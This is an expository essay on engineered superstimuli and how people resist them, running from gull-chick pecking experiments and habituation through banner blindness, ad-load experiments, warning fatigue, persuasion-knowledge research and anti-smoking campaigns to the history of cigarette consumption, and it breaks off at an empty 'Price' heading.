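# How people and societies resist products engineered to exploit human drives

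## What engineered superstimuli are and what can weaken them

A supernormal stimulus triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, described the effect in birds in the mid-twentieth century. Psychologists later applied the idea to people, arguing that cigarettes, slot machines, sugary drinks, advertising and social media feeds act on human drives much as a painted dummy acts on a young gull. An engineered superstimulus is a product deliberately designed or tuned to work this way.

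Some of people's defences against such products are automatic, and others took decades of political effort. A countermeasure is anything a person, group or state does that reduces a product's hold on its users or the harm it causes. Examples include taxes, bans, lawsuits, social disapproval, drugs that dull an appetite, and learning to ignore advertisements.

### The red rod

The idea starts from the observation that an animal responds to only a little of what it can see. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen (1948) reviewed experiments with dummies and concluded that innate behaviour depends on a few features, which he called sign stimuli. Male sticklebacks defending a territory attacked crude models with a red belly far more intensely than models without red, and realism of shape made little difference. A robin would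 attack a bare tuft of red feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. The effects of the features also add up, so a model's strength in one could compensate for weakness in another. A dummy that exaggerates these features and leaves out the rest may therefore provoke a stronger response than the real thing.

The famous example of a superstimulus comes from herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get the parent to bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked hardest at a long thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test on a related species with 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. Their preference for the rod was clear but not overwhelming.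 In 30 seconds they pecked it 21.7 times on average, about 27 per cent more than the 17.1 times they pecked a card model of an adult's head in profile.

The reason the rod works is less clear. Tinbergen and Perdeck guessed that it resembles the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith also made a model of that view, but it drew 16.2 pecks, no better than the profile. She found some support for another explanation, that the rod shares features with the worms and small fish that chicks eat, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. Such a preference can stay hidden until the species encounters something that triggers it.

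### Misfiring by accident and tuning on purpose

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applied the idea to human products in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* reports that she counts junk food, pornography, television and big-eyed stuffed toys as such stimuli, and thinks their makers sometimes exploit the effect intentionally. She also pointed out that people live among these artificial objects all the time, while a bird that keeps sliding off an oversized polka-dotted egg can leave the laboratory and go back to ordinary eggs.

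Applying the findings on gulls to people is an analogy, and Tinbergen's own account limits it. He confined sign stimuli to innate behaviour and held that learned responses depend on far more of the situation, but much of what draws a person to a particular drink or app is learned. Peak shift, a finding from experimental psychology, partly answers this objection. Ross-Smith explains that an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often responds most strongly to an exaggerated version of the rewarded one, which it has never met. Exaggeration can therefore work on acquired tastes as well as inborn ones, and some researchers regard peak shift and the response to superstimuli as essentially the same effect.

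Many products make evolved drives misfire even though nobody designed them to. In *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, Yong and Kanazawa use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for a new environment in which an adaptation stops being adaptive. Their examples include the house, which began as shelter from weather and predators and came to contain a couch, a television and a remote control without anyone having to study human laziness.

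Tuning is a different process, and Ross-Smith's preparations are a small example of it. To choose the rod's dimensions, she painted knitting needles of seven diameters, from 1 to 12 millimetres, showed them to 54 chicks and counted pecks. The thinnest drew 13.3 in half a minute, those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres drew 18.6, and the thickest drew 15.7. She ran similar trials on the number and width of the stripes, and built the rod for her main test from the results. An optimizer works in the same way. It is any process, such as a firm running experiments, that keeps changing a product to raise a measured target like sales or time spent. It can succeed without anybody knowing why the target moves, just as Ross-Smith could improve the rod's dimensions without knowing why it appealed to chicks.

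Hendlin (2018), in *I Am a Fake Loop*, extends this idea by treating advertising as a form of mimicry that selection shapes only for profit. On this view, most people in the business no more intend its full effect than a mimicking insect does. That seems too generous to a firm that deliberately runs experiments on its customers, but selection works the same way whether or not the effect is intended. Whatever raises the measured number survives, regardless of side effects that nobody measures.

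In nature, a shared interest between two animals can limit how strongly one stimulates the other. Ross-Smith suggests that adult gulls would gain little from bills as exciting as the rod, because frantic pecking uses up chicks' energy and the chicks must also switch their attention to the food. Parent and chick both benefit from the chick's survival. A cuckoo chick shares no such interest with the birds that raise it, and its large, colourful gape and intense begging calls may stimulate them more than their own young can. Sellers fall somewhere between these cases because they need living customers who keep paying, but can profit for a long time from habits that harm them.

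A defence that works against an accidental misfire this year will probably work next year, because the misfire doesn't change. But an optimizer keeps measuring how people respond, and when a defence lowers the metric it is optimizing, it searches for a version of the product that the defence doesn't work against.

### Habituation: the response that wears off

Gull chicks have a simple defence against even the stimulus they like best, which is to lose interest when they see it too often. This distorted Tinbergen's original data on bill colour, in which chicks pecked more at a black patch than at the red one they were supposed to prefer. He later blamed his procedure, since he had shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures without running the corrected test. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran both versions with replicas of the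 models. The chicks pecked most at red when they saw every model equally often, but not when they saw red more often than the other colours.

In habituation, a response weakens because its stimulus is repeated without consequence. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes it as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches the senses at any moment. It differs from muscle fatigue or dulled senses because the animal can still perceive the stimulus and respond to it.

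The psychologist Allan Wagner's model offers one explanation of why responses to a repeated stimulus weaken. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) tested it by simulation. The model treats the mind's representation of a stimulus as a large set of elements. The first presentation activates most of them, which produces the response. They soon enter a refractory state, in which they can't be reactivated, and return to rest only slowly. If the stimulus is repeated too early, many elements are still unavailable, and in one simulation the repeat produced about half the peak activity of the first presentation. Over several sessions, the surroundings also come to predict the stimulus, and this prediction alone puts some elements into the refractory state before the stimulus appears. The decline within a session is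 therefore temporary, but some of the decline across sessions persists, at least in the place where it developed.

The standard description is older than the model. Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a course handout, gives in a line each. Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised the list in *Habituation revisited* (2009) and added a tenth, that some of the decline can last for days or weeks. Several of the features matter for anyone trying to sell or resist a product:

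- The response falls with repetition, quickly at first, and levels off. It falls faster when repetitions come close together.
- After a pause it recovers at least partly, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the decline comes sooner.
- It is specific to the stimulus. The 1966 list put this the other way round and said that habituation generalizes to other stimuli. Both hold by degrees: the less a new stimulus resembles the old one, the less of the decline carries over.
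- A different stimulus, usually a strong one, can restore the response to the old one. This is dishabituation, and it too weakens with repeated use.
- Weak stimuli lose their effect fastest, and very intense ones may show no measurable decline.

Sensitization is the opposite change, in which a response grows with repetition or after a strong stimulus, as when soft sounds startle someone who has just heard a gunshot.

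A seller could apply this list by making the product stronger, varying it and leaving gaps between exposures. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that habituation happens with rewards too, even though an enjoyable stimulus has a consequence. Animals that worked to switch on a light slowed down within a session, which a full stomach can't explain. Food loses its effect more slowly than light. When people's responding for one food has declined, a new food restores it. Watching television during a meal can have a similar effect and increase how much they eat. The same review presents evidence that stimulant drugs slow this loss of effect. If that holds for nicotine, a stimulant, a cigarette may interfere with one of the processes that would otherwise make smoking dull.

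### Tolerance: the effect that wears off

Tolerance is a reduced effect from the same dose after repeated use. It resembles habituation on a graph, but it can lead the user to take more rather than less.

Richard Solomon and John Corbit's explanation, the opponent-process theory of 1974, is that any strong pleasant or unpleasant state sets off a second process that pushes the other way. The first process rises and falls with the stimulus, while the second starts late, fades slowly and grows stronger with use. A person feels the difference between the two. Early doses of a drug therefore bring strong pleasure and a mild aftermath. After many doses, the opponent process cancels most of the pleasure and outlasts the drug, so the user feels little while the drug is active and feels bad afterwards. Another dose relieves the bad feeling, which gives the user a reason to continue even when the enjoyment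 has mostly gone.

Shepard Siegel showed that part of this opposition is learned. The room, the needle and the ritual regularly come before the drug, and in time the body starts to counteract the drug as soon as they appear. In 1982 he and his colleagues gave rats a very large dose of heroin. Nearly all the rats with no experience of the drug died. Among experienced rats with the same drug history, about two thirds died when they received the dose in an unfamiliar room, compared with about a third in the room where they usually received heroin. Siegel's account also implies that a former user who meets the old cues may have the same response without the drug and feel it as craving.

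The distinction matters because people can respond to the same loss of effect in opposite ways. Suppose that a repeated video advertisement loses 20 per cent of its pull at each showing, and that a drug loses 20 per cent of its effect per unit at each use. The viewer looks at the advertisement for less time, while the drug user takes a larger dose to get the original effect.

| Occasion | Seconds spent looking | Units needed for the same effect |
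|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 24.4 |
| Total | about 34 | about 82 |

With no weakening, both totals would be 50. The same rate of decline cuts exposure by a third in one column and raises it by nearly two thirds in the other. The columns differ only in whether the person tries to keep the effect constant. Real users do not increase their exposure indefinitely, because money and side effects limit them.

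Habituation protects people from a particular stimulus, but much less from a product that offers an endless supply of new ones. A person bored by one short video can swipe to the next, so their total viewing time need not fall.

### Where countermeasures act, and how to judge them

Superstimuli can be weakened at several points, starting with a person's attention and knowledge. Web users learn not to look where advertisements usually appear, which researchers call banner blindness. People also build up persuasion knowledge, an understanding of how and why others try to persuade them and how to cope with it. Knowledge is of limited help against present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now, so some people restrict their own later choices. Drugs can act directly on biology by changing the appetite or blocking the reward. Shared norms can make a habit embarrassing or a refusal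 easy. The other interventions change the product's design or price, or determine whether anyone may sell it. Barrett makes recommendations at both ends of this range. She wants people to understand their instincts and governments to regulate where public health is at risk.

A defence within the person does not stop the seller from adjusting the product further, but a rule about the product can limit those adjustments if it covers the feature that exploits the human drive.

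Four questions help to tell whether a countermeasure succeeded. The first is whether exposure fell, so that people saw, bought or used less of the product. The second is whether harm fell, which needs separate evidence because light users may account for most of the drop in exposure while heavy users suffer most of the harm. The third is how the seller responded. The fourth is how long the measure took to work, counting from when the harm was known, because a measure that takes forty years leaves many people harmed in the meantime.

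It is hard to tell how well taxes and bans work because researchers can rarely assign them at random. Instead, they rely on natural experiments, in which a change outside their control, such as a new law, affects some people and not others. If one city taxes sugary drinks and its neighbour does not, researchers can use the neighbour to estimate what would have happened without the tax. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the two cities would otherwise have followed similar trends.

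Displacement, in which users or sellers move from a restricted product to an unrestricted one, can break that assumption. A smoker might switch products, a gambler might change websites, or a shopper might drive across a city boundary. Suppose each city sells 100 crates of sugary drinks a week, and after the tax, sales fall to 70 in the taxed city and rise to 110 in the other because shoppers cross over. Comparing the two changes would suggest that the tax cut sales by 40 crates, but sales across both cities fell by only 20.

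## Advertising: learning to ignore it and learning to distrust it

Most people encounter advertisements more often than any other engineered stimulus, and they have two easy defences against them. With practice, they stop looking at advertisements without having to decide to. They can also look but discount what they see, because they know someone is trying to sell them something. Both defences reduce the return on advertising, so the companies that sell it have studied them closely.

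### Banner blindness

The online magazine HotWired ran the first banner advertisements on the web in 1994, and within a few years hardly anyone clicked on them. According to Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant, 2 per cent of banner views led to a click in 1995, 0.5 per cent in late 1998 and 0.2 per cent in May 2000. In 1996 the advertising company DoubleClick found that the chance of someone clicking on a banner fell from 2.7 per cent to less than 1 per cent by the fourth exposure. A low click rate doesn't prove that people have stopped looking at banners, because they might look and not care.

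In 1998, Jan Benway and David Lane tested directly whether people notice banners on websites. They asked people to find items on a site and made a large graphical banner the quickest route to some of them. Most people missed the banner, an effect Benway and Lane named banner blindness. In a second experiment, with 72 people, they varied the banner's position, colours, animation and likeness to an advertisement. Afterwards, 55 of 71 people could not recognize banners that would have helped them.

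Benway's later thesis, *Banner blindness*, makes it doubtful that these people were simply detecting and avoiding advertisements. Her participants also missed banners in small plain text that looked nothing like advertising. Animation made no difference, but a bright background behind one item in a list of search results did attract them. She attributes this to people looking only where links are dense when they search. Appearance seems to matter too. In eye-tracking studies, Nielsen (2007) found that users almost never look at anything resembling an advertisement, whether or not it is one. Position matters even for plain text advertisements, since users in *Text Advertising Blindness* missed information on the right side of the page more often than at the top.

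"Blindness" is too strong a word for some eye-tracking results. *Is banner blindness genuine?* (Hervet, Guérard and colleagues, 2011) tracked people's gaze on a site where they were reading rather than searching, and most of them looked at the advertisements at least once. *Are we really blind to Internet banners?* (Jarrett, 2011) describes the experiment. Thirty-two people read eight pages about choosing a digital camera, and the third, fourth, seventh and eighth pages carried a small text advertisement in the same place. People looked at the advertisement on 37 per cent of the 128 occasions when one appeared. They looked longer at those on the third and seventh pages than at those on the fourth and eighth, which each came straight after another page with an advertisement. The advertisements on consecutive pages differed, so people had apparently learned to ignore the place. Two pages without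 advertising were enough to undo this, much as a habituated response recovers after a rest. Jarrett advises advertisers to leave some pages empty and move the advertisement around.

How much people look at ads also depends on what they are doing. Simonetti and Bigne (2024), in *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, put three banners between the paragraphs of a sports article and tracked the eyes of 100 people in Spain. While reading, people spent 5.5 per cent of their time looking at the banners, which covered 10 per cent of the content area. When they saw the same page again and had to choose one thing to click, the share rose to 11.9 per cent. Everyone did the tasks in that order, so part of the rise may come from having already read the article.

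Although participants looked away from the banners, a large share recognized two of the three the next day and still did a week later. How long they had looked at a banner did not predict whether they recognized it. They recognized the third, for a cleaning robot, no better than chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because everyone had seen the page twice, the second time while looking for something to click. Hervet's group used a harder test, in which people tried to read blurred versions of the advertisements. People who had browsed the site did better than those who hadn't only if the advertisements had matched the topic of the pages.

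An advertisement might also work on people who don't remember it. Lee and Ahn (2012), in *Attention to Banner Ads and Their Effectiveness*, point out that exposure can change how someone feels without leaving a conscious memory. Xiang Fang, Surendra Singh and Rohini Ahluwalia found support for this in 2007, when students read an article while a banner flashed above it. The more often the banner had appeared, the more they liked it. But in 2011, Brittany Duff and Ronald Faber found that, under some conditions, people came to dislike advertisements they had needed to ignore to finish a task. The effect of ignoring advertisements on what people later like is therefore unsettled.

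### How Google measured learned inattention

Google earns money when people click on the advertisements beside its search results, so it had a reason to find out whether showing more of them now would teach people to ignore them later. An ordinary A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups, measures this poorly. People who see more advertisements click differently right away because their page is different, and any learned change is small by comparison. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect also changes with the seasons and with system updates, and that these changes can hide the learning completely.

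They solved this by comparing people who were seeing the same page but had seen different pages in the past. In the simplest version, one group sees more advertisements than usual for about three months while a control group sees the usual number. Then both groups see the usual page. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they learned during those three months.

This design gives an answer only at the end, so the team added another group, drawn afresh every day from a large pool of people who normally saw the usual page. On the sixtieth day, this group is seeing the heavy load more or less for the first time, while the long-term group is seeing it for the sixtieth. The difference between their click rates that day measures how much the long-term group has learned so far. The team called this the cookie-day method because Google identified browsers by their cookies,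 small files that a website stores on a computer.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that, across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click on advertisements shifted quickly at first and then levelled off, as it also would with habituation. Willingness rose in some cases and fell in others, which the paper traced to the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, judged by relevance and by the page behind the link. Poor advertisements produced ads blindness, a lower willingness to click, while good ones produced a greater willingness, which the team called sightedness.

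A small change in clicking matters because advertising revenue is a product of several rates. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, give a version of Google's formula for LinkedIn, the professional network:

Revenue = sessions × advertisements shown per session × clicks per advertisement shown × price per click

A company can raise the second rate whenever it likes, and revenue goes up immediately. The other rates may then fall. People learn to ignore the advertisements, or they visit less often, or advertisers get poorer results and stop bidding. Suppose that a site has 1,000 sessions and charges $1 a click:

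| | Advertisements per session | Clicks per advertisement | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 5% | $100 |
| First week | 3 | 4% | $120 |
| After several months | 3 | 3.2% | $96 |

A company that stopped this experiment after a week would conclude that more advertising pays.

In 2011 Google responded to its results by changing the auction that decides which advertisements appear, so that the ranking took account of an advertisement's effect on later clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and his colleagues report that this was good for the business as well as for users. Users had not organized, but their habit of ignoring advertisements had led a dominant seller of advertising to show fewer of them on an important product. This was possible because Google is paid by the click, so ignored advertisements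 earned it nothing, and because it ran its tests for long enough to see the loss. Google still wanted people to click, and the new auction was partly a way to undo their habit of ignoring advertisements.

Other platforms have found less reason to limit advertising. LinkedIn used the same design, with about a million members in each long-term group, and varied the minimum gap between advertisements in the feed. Members who got more advertisements became less likely to click on each one, and those who got fewer became more likely. After three months this learned effect was still growing, but it was much smaller than the immediate effect, and more advertising mostly still meant more revenue.

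The most detailed recent figures come from an Android app store in Asia. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than five million users to see between one and six sponsored results for 66 days. Going from one to six raised revenue per user by 43 per cent, but cut app installs by up to 5 per cent and daily engagement by up to 2.2 per cent. People also searched up to 3 per cent more, probably because they had trouble finding what they wanted.

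Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then built an algorithm that uses recent revenue and installs to choose the number of advertisements for each search term. It earned as much revenue as always showing five advertisements and produced about 3 per cent more installs. In effect, it shows more advertisements for search terms where people still click on them.

### Advertisers' replies, and ad blockers

Once people had learned to ignore the edges of the page, advertisers moved into the middle of it. Simonetti and Bigne recommend this placement to brands, based on their own results, because a reader scrolling through an article has to pass the advertisements between paragraphs. Native advertising goes further by making the advertisement look like the articles or posts around it. In a 2016 experiment, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a sponsored article on a news site, and fewer than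 8 per cent identified it as advertising. Those who did tended to think less of it. Ignoring advertisements and distrusting them both depend on recognising them, which native advertising makes harder.

Personalized advertising relies instead on relevance, which Google had found keeps people looking. In 2019 Google switched off personalization for a small random share of users, and average publisher revenue from those users fell by 52 per cent among the 500 largest sites. That probably overstates what a general ban would cost, because advertisers in the test could spend their money on users they could still identify. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Replacing targeted advertisements with untargeted ones sharply reduced clicks and also reduced users' engagement with Facebook in the long run.

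Users next turned to software that removes advertisements, so that they no longer had to ignore them. Blockthrough, a company that helps publishers earn money from people with ad blockers, estimated that about 900 million people used one in 2023. Ad blockers reduce exposure to advertising immediately and by a lot, which is more than most countermeasures achieve, but they leave the rest of the product unchanged or make it more pleasant. When the extension in the Facebook experiment hid 82 per cent of advertisements, people spent 6 per cent more time on the platform. Readers of a news website who adopted ad blockers went on to read between 21.5 and 43.3 per cent more articles. A newspaper may welcome that effect, but it makes a blocker slightly counterproductive for someone trying to spend less time on a social feed.

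The small effect on Facebook also means that annoyance does little to restrain a platform. If people spend only 6 per cent more time there when four fifths of the advertisements are removed, adding some will not drive many away. The response was clearer for audio, which listeners cannot look away from. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov varied the number of advertisements on Pandora, an internet radio service, for 21 months. Listening fell steadily as advertisements increased, but the company recovered part of the loss because some people switched to the paid version.

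Sellers have responded to ad blockers by negotiating with their makers and by controlling the software the blockers run on. Since 2011 Adblock Plus, one of the best-known blockers, has let through advertisements that meet limits on size and placement, and it charges large companies for this. The arrangement restricts the form of advertising without legislation. Google replaced the system that extensions run on in its Chrome browser, which disabled the full version of uBlock Origin, another popular blocker, in 2024 and 2025. Google gave security, privacy and performance as its reasons.

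### Warnings wear out as well

People get used to warnings by the same process, but in this case it harms them. In a 2015 study, Bonnie Anderson, Brock Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing of a warning and kept falling, but it fell less when the warning looked different each time. Anthony Vance and other members of the group followed up in 2018 with a three-week field experiment on warnings about risky phone apps. People heeded the changing warnings for longer than the fixed ones.

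Some warnings still work after many repetitions. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked past at most a quarter of those about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, which are more often false alarms. People learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to mean nothing, and dismissing several boxes a day, including cookie consent banners, gives them frequent practice.

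The same decline occurs with health warnings on cigarette packs. Canada introduced large picture warnings in 2001, while the United States kept the small text warnings it had used since the 1980s. In surveys of smokers between 2002 and 2011, Sara Hitchman and colleagues found that smokers in both countries noticed the warnings less and thought about them less over time. The decline was steeper in Canada, but the Canadian warnings were still more effective at the end. Making the warnings stronger therefore helped for a time. Canada kept the same pictures for more than a decade. The European Union now requires member states to rotate three sets of pictures, one each year, which is sensible but still very slow compared with advertisers, who can test a new version every day.

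### Persuasion knowledge

Knowledge should in principle be a more flexible defence than inattention, since someone who understands a trick might recognize it in a new place. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described how this works in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. A person facing a sales pitch draws on what they know about the subject, the seller and persuasion itself. The most important event in the model is a change of meaning, as when a customer enjoys a shop assistant's compliment and then realizes that it is a sales technique. The customer now treats the compliment as information about the assistant, and may become wary or amused, or may still buy the product.

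In their model, Friestad and Wright held that people use persuasion knowledge to pursue their own goals, and resisting persuasion is only one of those goals. They also expected this knowledge to change over time. As people learn about a tactic, it works differently on them, and sellers who notice this look for a new one.

Using knowledge of persuasion tactics takes effort and a reason to be suspicious. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani showed this in 2000 with stories about a salesperson who flatters a customer. People who observed the exchange suspected a motive, but those who took the customer's role, and had the purchase to think about, were less suspicious unless the motive was obvious, for example because the flattery came before the sale rather than after it. Advertising mostly reaches people who are busy with something else, so they may not apply what they know about a tactic.

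In a 2022 meta-analysis of this literature, Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi found that, on average, people who recognize a persuasion attempt think less well of the message and its source, though the size of the effect varies considerably with the circumstances. Most of the underlying experiments measure opinions or intentions a few minutes after a single exposure. They are good evidence that recognition changes what people think of an advertisement, but they don't reliably show whether it changes what people buy a month later.

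Children are especially likely to understand advertising without acting on what they know. Esther Rozendaal and colleagues argued in 2011 that advertising lessons had concentrated on teaching children what advertising is for, although children who know this often don't think of it while watching an advert. They suggested teaching a general dislike or scepticism of advertising, which takes less thought to apply.

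Labels that disclose advertising have the same problem. In 2019 Anna Coates and colleagues showed 151 children aged 9 to 11 a video of a popular YouTuber promoting either an unhealthy snack, with or without a notice that it was an advertisement, or something that wasn't food, and then let them eat. Children who had seen the notice ate 41 per cent more of the promoted snack than children in the non-food group, while those who had seen the snack without the notice did not differ reliably from that group. The notice gave no protection in this experiment, though one small study is not enough to conclude that labels increase the effect of advertising.

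### Teaching people to resist

Part of the problem is that people think advertising is a danger to others but not to themselves. Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues called this the illusion of invulnerability, and in 2002 they published three studies of a short lesson designed to overcome it. The lesson taught students to tell advertisements with a real authority, such as an expert speaking about their own field, from those with a fake one, such as an actor dressed as a stockbroker. Afterwards students found the fake authorities less persuasive and the real ones more persuasive, so they had not just become more cynical. The effect carried over to advertisements they had not seen in the lesson and persisted some days later, outside the laboratory.

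The third study compared two ways of telling students that they were vulnerable. Simply asserting it did little. The effective way was to have them rate a misleading advertisement and then point out that, if they had found it convincing, they had been fooled. However, the students had learned about only one tactic, and the new advertisements used it too. The study is therefore not evidence that someone who can spot a fake stockbroker will also resist a free trial that renews automatically.

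In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments, with 11,759 people in all, that followed participants for longer. They tested inoculation, in which people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique, with an explanation, before they meet the real thing. The experiments were about misinformation, but advertising uses some of the same techniques. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. A reminder restored some of the lost effect, and the effect lasted about as long as people remembered the lesson.

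Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested inoculation on Instagram by showing a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 376,000 users in Britain. In a quiz that 806 people answered, those who had seen the video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and an advantage remained after five months. The people who chose to answer may have been unusually interested in the topic. Behaviour is harder to change than quiz answers. Sze Yuh Nina Wang and colleagues, also in 2025, tested inoculation inside a simulated social media feed and found only limited effects.

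The best evidence that a lesson about marketing can change what people consume is a trial at a Texas school, which Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa reported in 2019. Half of the 362 pupils, aged about 13 and 14, had ordinary lessons on healthy eating. The others read an exposé of how food companies engineer junk food to be hard to stop eating and aim their marketing at young children and poor people. These pupils then drew graffiti on food advertisements to make the ads truthful. The researchers wanted healthy eating to look like defiance of manipulative adults, since teenagers care about independence and fairness.

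School cafeteria records show that, over the following three months, boys who had read the exposé bought 31 per cent fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks than boys in the comparison group. Both boys and girls came to have less favourable automatic reactions to junk food marketing, but the girls' purchases did not differ between the groups. Evidently, changing someone's view of advertising is not enough to change what they eat. Nobody knows what the pupils ate at home, so the boys may have eaten some of those snacks there instead. Still, three months of real purchases is much better evidence than we have for most advertising lessons.

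Bryan and his colleagues built on an idea that the "truth" campaign had already tried on a much larger scale. The campaign began in Florida in 1998, funded by the state's settlement with tobacco companies, and went national in 2000 under the American Legacy Foundation. It told teenagers that tobacco executives were deceiving them, whereas earlier campaigns had told them that smoking was dangerous, which most of them knew. In one advertisement, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the number of Americans whom tobacco killed each day.

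In Florida, the share of middle school pupils who smoked fell from 18.5 to 11.1 per cent in two years, and the share in high school from 27.4 to 22.6 per cent. Other things were changing at the same time, including the price of cigarettes. To isolate the effect of the national campaign, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues used the fact that it reached some television markets much more heavily than others. Smoking fell faster where teenagers had more chances to see the advertisements. Nationally, it dropped from 25.3 to 18.0 per cent of pupils between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22 per cent of the decline, or roughly one and a half percentage points, to the campaign. As in any natural experiment, the markets that received more of the campaign may have differed in other ways. But the study measured smoking itself, across a whole country and over several years, on a far larger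 scale than any classroom trial.

Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign in the same period, with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." Farrelly's group found that teenagers who had seen its advertisements felt more favourable towards the tobacco industry. Lorillard, another cigarette maker, spent years in a legal dispute over whether "truth" broke a clause in the national settlement that forbade the foundation to vilify tobacco companies. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. By then "truth" had lost most of its income, because the settlement required the companies to continue the main payments after five years only if they kept almost all of the American cigarette market, and they had not.

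## Smoking: a decline that took generations

Smoking was already declining before the teenagers targeted by the "truth" campaign were born. In the mid-1960s, 42 per cent of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9 per cent did, according to ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). Few addictive products have lost so many of their users. Governments tried different measures in different years, which gives researchers a lot to compare.

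### The rise of the cigarette

Until the 1880s, workers rolled cigarettes by hand, each making at most a few thousand a day. The American inventor James Bonsack then patented a machine that could make 120,000 in ten hours. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* credits this machine with revolutionizing the industry. Demand grew more slowly than supply. Cigarettes made up 2 per cent of tobacco sales in 1900 but more than 80 per cent by 1950, according to *The 500-year Cultural & Economic Trajectory of Tobacco*.

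CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999) lists several reasons for the growth of smoking in the United States: new blends and curing methods produced smoke that people could inhale, safety matches let them light cigarettes anywhere, and mass advertising promoted them. Inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, and drugs that act quickly are generally more addictive. Companies also gave away branded cigarettes, notably to soldiers. By 1955, seven in ten American men aged 25 to 44 smoked, as did four in ten women, according to PBS's *Cigarettes*.

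The table shows how many cigarettes the average American adult smoked in a year. The figures up to 1980 come from Infoplease's *Cigarette Consumption, United States, 1900-2011* (2019), except for the 1963 peak, which comes from the CDC's history. The last two are from CDC (2007).

| Year | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 |
| 1920 | 665 |
| 1940 | 1,976 |
| 1950 | 3,522 |
| 1963 | 4,345 |
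| 1980 | 3,851 |
| 2000 | 2,049 |
| 2004 | 1,814 |

Smoking was even more common among British men. In 1948, 82 per cent of them used tobacco in some form, as did 41 per cent of women, according to *Smoking statistics* by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British campaigning charity.

### What people did when they learned of the harm

Lung cancer killed 4.9 of every 100,000 American men in 1930 and became steadily more common after that. In 1939 a German doctor, Franz Müller, compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men and found 3 non-smokers among the patients and 14 among the healthy men. Few people outside Germany noticed his study, but the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill cited it when they published a much larger comparison, *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950).

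Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed hospital patients with lung cancer, and similar patients with other diseases, about how much they had smoked. Among male smokers, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had been smoking at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5 per cent of those without it. The risk rose with the amount smoked, and Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in the disease, although patients might have misremembered and some unknown trait might have led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Doll later recalled that they followed this with a study of British doctors, which revealed many other harmful effects of smoking.

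In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reviewed about 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44 per cent in 1958 to 78 per cent in 1968, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Smoking habits changed more slowly. Many smokers quit in January and February 1964 but started again in March. Cigarette sales set new records in 1965 and 1966, according to American Heritage. But the population was growing, and consumption per adult never returned to its 1963 level.

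Information still reduced smoking considerably over the longer term. Damien de Walque reconstructed Americans' smoking histories from 1940 to 2000 and found that smoking fell earliest and furthest among the most educated, who probably heard the evidence first and trusted it more. Meanwhile, tobacco companies publicly disputed the science and sold low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers.

Lung cancer deaths took even longer to fall, because the disease usually develops decades after a person starts to smoke. The death rate among American men reached 75.6 per 100,000 in 1990, about 27 years after consumption peaked, and has since fallen by more than half. Someone who judged the countermeasures by lung cancer deaths in 1985 would have thought they had failed.

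### Price

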